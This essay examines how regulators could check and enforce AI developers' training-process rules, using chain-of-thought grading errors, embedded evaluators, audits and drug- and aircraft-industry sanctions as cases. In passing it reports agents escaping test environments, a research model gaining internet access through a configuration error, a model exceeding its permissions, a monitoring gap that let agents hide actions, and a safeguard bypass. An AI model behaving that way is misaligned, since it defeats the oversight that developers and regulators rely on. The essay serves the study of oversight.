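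The review depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. Redwood saw a draft before publication and struggled to evaluate key claims until OpenAI added answers to its most important questions. The amount of RL computation remained secret. Redwood writes that the evidence looks very reasonable to a reader who trusts OpenAI to report fairly, but would not convince one who suspects it of picking favourable results. A regulator needs evidence that would convince the suspicious reader, because a company with something to hide could publish the same kind of post.

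Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on any bad habits in the reasoning. That training, or the side effects of rewarding final answers, may matter more than the 1.5%.

### What an outside inspector could have seen

An inspector with access only to the finished models would almost certainly have missed these errors. Even Redwood's staff, who follow the subject closely, praised OpenAI in their article on Anthropic for apparently having kept its chain of thought free of such pressure, but OpenAI's scan later showed that it hadn't.

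Confidential documents aren't enough either. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 in February and March, about a month before Anthropic disclosed the 8% error. A reviewer can learn about an error from such a report only if the company has already found it. To find the error independently, the inspector would have needed a random sample of the actual inputs to the scoring code from the whole run. This request is commercially sensitive because environments are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but the inspector could read 100 of them on the company's premises and take away only the result.

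Both companies wanted to keep the chain of thought out of scoring, at least by the time of the 2026 errors, so the threat of punishment would have added little. A rule requiring a scan of every training run would have improved the evidence of safety, so the enforcement loss could be negative in this case.

### Reports from staff

Employees can reveal things that records leave out, such as a manager's instruction to skip a test. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff can't report a mistake that nobody has noticed, so these protections would not have helped with the grading errors until someone at the company found them.

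Outsiders can also ask employees. During its 2025 review, METR wanted to interview Anthropic staff who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether theirs would match. By the time it published, it had managed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks, but METR could not check this.

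Staff may be afraid to talk to inspectors. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, were lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a regulator that relies on staff needs to say in advance what they may tell an inspector, because otherwise a company can describe a safety disclosure as a leak.

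### Audits and inspections

Outside experts test many frontier models before release, but few of these tests check whether the developer followed a process. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Developers can also decline to be tested. Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, a first for a major model. Anthropic broke no law, because the institute's tests are voluntary.

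Illinois's SB 315 will require annual compliance audits, which suit duties that change little, such as record-keeping. Annual audits would be slow to catch training errors, since training errors at Anthropic reached three models within a few months.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with who does the checking. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That gives developers a strong reason both to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. The White House Accord has no such register. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the resulting relationship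 between evaluators and developers as lopsided.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much each contributed.

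AI evaluation currently resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But developers give it access and free use of their models, which they could withdraw after a harsh report. A levy on developers and random assignment of evaluators would remove much of this pressure. However, few organisations have the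 skills at present, and a random choice among three or four would still be fairly predictable.

The FDA usually inspects US drug plants without notice, but it has traditionally told foreign plants weeks in advance. In 2014 and 2015 it tried unannounced and short-notice inspections in India. Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60%. Inspectors were also looking harder at Indian plants after the Ranbaxy scandal, so surprise may not explain all of the rise.

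Hospital studies give less support to unannounced inspections. Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced surveys and found no evidence that the unannounced ones detected more problems. In the United States, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the surrounding weeks (7.03% against 7.21%). Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were in the building, so even an unannounced visit doesn't show how they normally work.

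These results make sense if surprise matters mainly when a firm can hide something at short notice. A factory can shred its records in an afternoon, while three weeks is too little time for a hospital to retrain its staff. In AI, an inspector could get the benefit of surprise without arriving unannounced, by waiting until training runs have finished before choosing which to examine. The developer would have to keep complete logs of every run, and daily hashes of the logs would show whether it had changed them.

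A common objection to audits is that they reward paperwork. An auditor can easily confirm that a document exists, so companies write excellent documents without changing their work, as may have happened with Ontario's surgical checklists. An audit that checked only documents would have passed Anthropic in early 2026, since the company had a policy on the chain of thought and a review process for its environments.

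The objection is right about audits that only review documents. An auditor who pulled 100 inputs to the scoring code would have learned in a few hours whether it received the chain of thought. No policy document contained that information. Checking what the code received is a factual matter, and much easier than determining whether a model is safe. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers still can't effectively evaluate even the simplest forms of AI, let alone groups of interacting agents. Audits are therefore best at enforcing narrow process controls, and they deserve less trust when they certify that a company's overall plan is adequate.

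### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the same argument applies to the grading errors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

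Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work, which would make it harder for anyone to speak to them in confidence.

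Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly, but can't veto the findings. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

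METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, and that it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. Withholding it could leave a serious gap in checking a rule about the chain of thought, since a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them or end their contract.

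METR's separate work on how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows the value of deep access. After reviewing private data from the company, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider without that data could hardly have made the second judgement. But readers can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted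 that they made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others speed up too.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact a finding just because it dislikes it. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, say when OpenAI has refused.

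In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He also points out that none of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators may therefore learn a great deal about the models without doing the check that a regulator of process controls would most need.

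### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Some researchers hope to replace trust in people with technical proof. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, AI chips would occasionally save a hash of the model's weights during training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. An inspector would later pick segments of the training at random, run them again from the record and compare the results with the saved hashes. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments, repeating 60 of them would expose it with a probability of

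1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If the run had 10,000 segments, the check would add only 0.6% to the computing cost. The inspector would still need a secure place to run secret code on secret data. Rounding also makes large training runs give slightly different results when repeated, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. A dishonest developer might try to hide changes within that allowance.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid exposing the secrets. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the data or the weights. Producing one currently takes an enormous amount of computation. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and need a vast number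 of steps.

Chips with a secure mode are much faster. They can sign a statement of which program they loaded, and some AI chips already have this feature. But the design has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, which here is the company under inspection. In 2025 researchers published the TEE.fail attack, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign these statements from a machine the attacker can physically open. Regulators could add seals, cameras or visits to the data centre, but they would then still need the human inspectors that the chips were meant to replace.

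Even a perfect proof would have shown only that Anthropic's computers ran exactly the scoring code the company had registered. It would not have revealed the grading errors, because the registered code itself exposed the chain of thought. To find them, somebody would still have had to test the code or read its input.

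## Responding to a breach without removing a product people rely on

Once an inspector confirms a breach, the regulator has to respond without doing more harm than the breach did. A company can treat a small fine as an ordinary expense and change nothing. Closing the factory or switching off the model would be harder to ignore, but it would also take away the product whose quality the rule protects. Drug regulators face this choice whenever a badly run factory makes a medicine that patients can't get elsewhere.

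### Escalating step by step

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the standard answer. A regulator starts with persuasion and becomes harsher only if the company doesn't cooperate, moving from warning letters to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Even if the regulator rarely revokes a licence, the possibility gives companies a good reason to take a warning letter seriously.

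The main criticism is that climbing one step at a time can be too slow. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that a regulator may have to start near the top when the risk is catastrophic. They also argued that the approach works poorly when a regulator deals with a company too rarely to build a relationship.

The pyramid also depends on a believable threat. If hospitals can't do without a drug, its manufacturer knows that the regulator is unlikely to close the factory, so the milder sanctions become somewhat less effective too. Regulators therefore need sanctions that hurt the company while leaving the product available.

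### Two drug factories

In June 2009 Genzyme, a US biotechnology company, found a virus in a production tank at its Allston plant in Boston. The virus isn't known to make people ill, but it harms the hamster cells that produce the company's drugs. The plant was the only source of Cerezyme and Fabrazyme, which replace missing enzymes in people with two rare inherited disorders, Gaucher disease and Fabry disease. Genzyme stopped production to clean the plant, and its stocks soon ran low. Doctors rationed both drugs, and many Fabry patients received about a third of their usual dose.

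The FDA had not ordered the stoppage. It had sent Genzyme a warning letter about manufacturing problems in February 2009, four months before the company found the virus. In November the FDA announced that some vials from the plant contained bits of steel, rubber or fibre. It left the drugs on the market and told doctors to check the vials for particles.

The heavier sanction came in May 2010, when Genzyme signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The company gave up $175 million in past profits and agreed to move vial filling out of its Allston plant by fixed dates. If it missed them, it would owe 18.5% of its revenue from the drugs it still filled there. The plant kept producing under an outside expert's supervision.

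The FDA let some Gaucher patients use two rival enzymes before it had approved either one. Fabry patients had fewer options, and full supplies of Fabrazyme returned only in 2012. Weidemann and colleagues (2014) followed 105 German patients for a year and found that symptoms such as pain became more common among those on a reduced dose. Doctors hadn't assigned the doses at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the increase.

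In the second case, FDA inspectors visited a plant in Gujarat in late 2022. The plant belonged to Intas, an Indian drug maker, and produced about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cheap and widely used cancer drug. The inspectors found bags of torn and shredded quality records, and an employee had poured acid on some of the papers. Intas then suspended production for the US market. The FDA declared a cisplatin shortage in February 2023, and a shortage of carboplatin, a related drug, followed in April.

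In a survey of 27 large US cancer centres that May, 70% were short of cisplatin and 93% were short of carboplatin. The effect on treatment seems to have been smaller. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania later found that prescriptions of such drugs for advanced cancer fell by about 3% over the whole shortage and about 15% at its worst. Hospitals presumably stretched their supplies, but an average can hide serious harm to patients at hospitals that ran out.

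In both cases the company stopped production itself, so harsh penalties were not to blame for the shortages. But the FDA would have faced the same shortages if it had closed either plant.

### How the FDA keeps the drugs available

The FDA has three main ways to keep a necessary drug on sale. It can let a plant continue under outside supervision, as it did at Allston. When it bans imports from a foreign factory, it can exempt particular drugs, often on condition that an independent expert checks each batch. In 2023, it banned imports from the Intas plant but exempted some drugs in short supply. It can also use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to act against a sale that breaks the rules. It did this in the same year when it allowed temporary imports of cisplatin from Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer whose version it had not approved.

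Critics object that these measures leave patients with poorly made drugs. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica counted more than 150 drugs or ingredients that the FDA had exempted from import bans since 2013. It reported that the agency didn't routinely test these drugs and that patients had no easy way to find out which ones they were taking.

The FDA defends its exemptions by arguing that going without cisplatin is more likely to harm a cancer patient than taking a drug from a badly run factory. This is a strong argument during a shortage. But checking each batch is a weak substitute for a well-run factory, since a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Manufacturers also learn from repeated exemptions that being hard to replace will protect them. A regulator can be stricter if it arranges for a second supplier or a stockpile in advance.

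### The cap on Boeing's production

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put pressure on Boeing without taking many aircraft away from airlines. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers hadn't reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection, and most returned to service within about three weeks. On 24 January, the agency announced that it would not let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. In practice, this limited production to 38 a month.

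In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month. Boeing planned to ask for further increases of five each, at least six months apart. Each increase gives the regulator another chance to check the factory, and Boeing has a financial reason to prepare for the check. At roughly $50 million per aircraft, building 38 a month instead of 42 postpones about $2.4 billion in sales a year. By comparison, in September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, for safety violations around the time of the accident.

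The cap's effect is hard to measure. Factory problems and a seven-week strike kept production below 38 for most of the first 18 months, so the cap often made no difference to output. Airlines waited longer for new aircraft, but they would have done so without the cap too.

In AI, the closest equivalent would be to forbid a developer from starting a larger training run or releasing a more capable model until it had fixed the process. Customers would keep the models they already had. The ban should exempt security fixes and improvements to safeguards, since delaying those would make the existing models more dangerous.

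### Penalties and market powers in AI

The European Union has the widest range of sanctions. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

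Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, misstates its compliance or doesn't report an incident. The state's attorney general enforces the law (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The White House Accord has no penalties, and PYMNTS reports that companies don't have to publish their audit results.

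Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million penalty equals about 11 minutes of revenue, while 3% of a year's revenue is about $1.4 billion. However, the EU limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, not a run rate, which is unaudited and usually equals a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. A developer that took in $10 billion last year would face a maximum fine of $300 million, even if its current run rate were $47 billion.

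The economist Gary Becker explained in 1968 why the chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If breaking a rule gains a company g and the chance of punishment is p, the fine F deters it only if

p × F > g

Suppose skipping an evaluation lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million, with a 20% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make skipping the evaluation unprofitable on average. A $1 million penalty reduces the expected gain by only $200,000. Penalties for several violations can add up, and lawsuits or lost customers may cost far more than the fine, but SB 53's penalty alone is unlikely to change the developer's decision.

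### Formal action by December 2026

European enforcement has started with relatively mild measures. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and others concerned security and outside evaluation. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself.

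In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of their test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information".

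A case over these incidents may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the EU's large fines would be little use against a breach during training.

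Opinions also differ on how quickly the Commission should escalate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports an official saying that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that had called for firmer enforcement, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If a regulator never goes beyond dialogue, developers may not believe it will fine them. But the Office is new, and losing its first big case because of a hasty investigation would damage its credibility too.

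California went to court first, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replies in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

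The state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can also count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

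California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The FDA obtained the same remedies from Genzyme, and neither requires switching off a product that people already use.

### The pauses and suspensions of 2026

The interruptions of 2026 give some idea of how partial measures affect users. OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of these interruptions, but the US government caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

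| Interruption | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training for models it planned to release | Use of released models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations and riskier RL tasks | Use of released models | Several weeks for the RL tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work with less capable models | 11 days |
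| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Use of GPT-6 Astra | No new date announced by early October |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | All customers' access | Use of other Claude models | 19 days for Fable 5 |

The training pauses seem to have had little effect on users. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, but it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If models improve by one task out of 100 each month, as in the earlier example, an 11-day delay would leave customers with a model that completes about 0.4 fewer tasks out of 100. Nobody has published a measurement of the real effect.

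OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

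The pause therefore improved security, but OpenAI decided for itself when to end it. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A regulator-ordered pause should end only after someone outside the company has checked the fixes.

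OpenAI also decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported in September. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. Users kept GPT-6 Astra but missed an upgrade whose value they can't judge.

### Why everyone lost Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 took a working product away from its customers. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* attributes these export controls to the Department of Commerce.

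The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making these arguments, and it ran the later tests of the other models itself. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

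Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which made the product slightly less useful. Anthropic published no figure for the increase.

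The case shows how a partial restriction can become a total one when the company can't carry it out precisely. A regulator that wants to restrict only some users or features should first find out whether developers can do so, and may need to require them to build the controls for it. The case can't show whether a suspension would improve a developer's behaviour, because the government wasn't punishing a breach of a process control.

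Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting a common scale for judging such bypasses. A bypass would score higher if it gave an attacker much more ability than existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to discover. A shared scale would help a government reserve suspensions for the worst cases, though the government shouldn't leave the scoring to the companies whose products could be suspended.

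### When a breach has caused no visible defect

Suppose a developer accidentally grades the chain of thought during part of a training run, in breach of a ban, and later tests find nothing wrong with the model. The model may still have learned to hide something. The regulator can compare its options by adding the remaining risk to the loss for users:

total loss = p × H × s + L

Here p is the chance that the model has a hidden defect, H is the harm a defective model would do, s is the share of that harm the response leaves in place, and L is what users lose. In the table, p is 3%, close to Redwood Research's estimate for one kind of hidden effect from OpenAI's grading errors. The other numbers, including H = 1,000, are invented.

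| Response | Remaining risk | Loss for users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Closer supervision, which halves the harm | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Restricted features, which prevent 80% of it | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With these numbers, restricting features is the best choice. Closer supervision would be better if the chance of a defect were below 2%, and withdrawal if it were above 16%. Withdrawal would also be best if the possible harm were ten times as large, which is Baldwin and Black's point about catastrophic risks.

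The loss from withdrawal depends on what users can switch to. An AI developer can often restore an older model within hours, while a drug company can't replace a contaminated batch that quickly. If the older model were good enough to reduce the loss from 40 to 10, withdrawal would become the best response in the table. The regulator should first check that the older model doesn't have the same error, since Anthropic's grading error affected three of its models. Withdrawal is much less useful once a developer has published the weights, because other people can keep running their copies.

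Restrictions work best when they apply to the uses that depend on the damaged safeguard. If a model's chain of thought became less trustworthy, the developer could still let it answer questions and edit text, but stop it from running long tasks unsupervised or changing the company's own security systems. For closer supervision, outside evaluators might read more of the model's work and approve the next training run before it starts. This approach suits a small error whose likely effects are slow and reversible.

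Retraining can repair the model itself, and the old version can usually stay in service meanwhile. How much training must be repeated depends on when the error happened. If it affected only the last 5% of a training run, the developer could return to an earlier saved version and repeat that part. Repeating a whole run would take far longer and could introduce new mistakes. A regulator could first require a smaller repeat without the error, like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-5.4 Instant, and require full retraining only if the two versions differed in a way that mattered.

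Whether to punish the company is a separate decision from whether to withdraw the model. A developer that hid a harmless breach may deserve a large fine, even though its model can stay on sale. If a developer reported a dangerous breach immediately, it may deserve no fine, even though the model has to be withdrawn. Both known sets of grading errors became public because the companies disclosed them. If every disclosure led to a fine, developers would have a reason to stop scanning their old training runs.

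According to Piper Alderman, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended limiting how far the authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it, and the government has agreed to explore similar protection for incident reports. Such protection should spare a company the fine but still require it to make repairs, and the company should lose it if it knew about the breach and waited for an inspector to find it.
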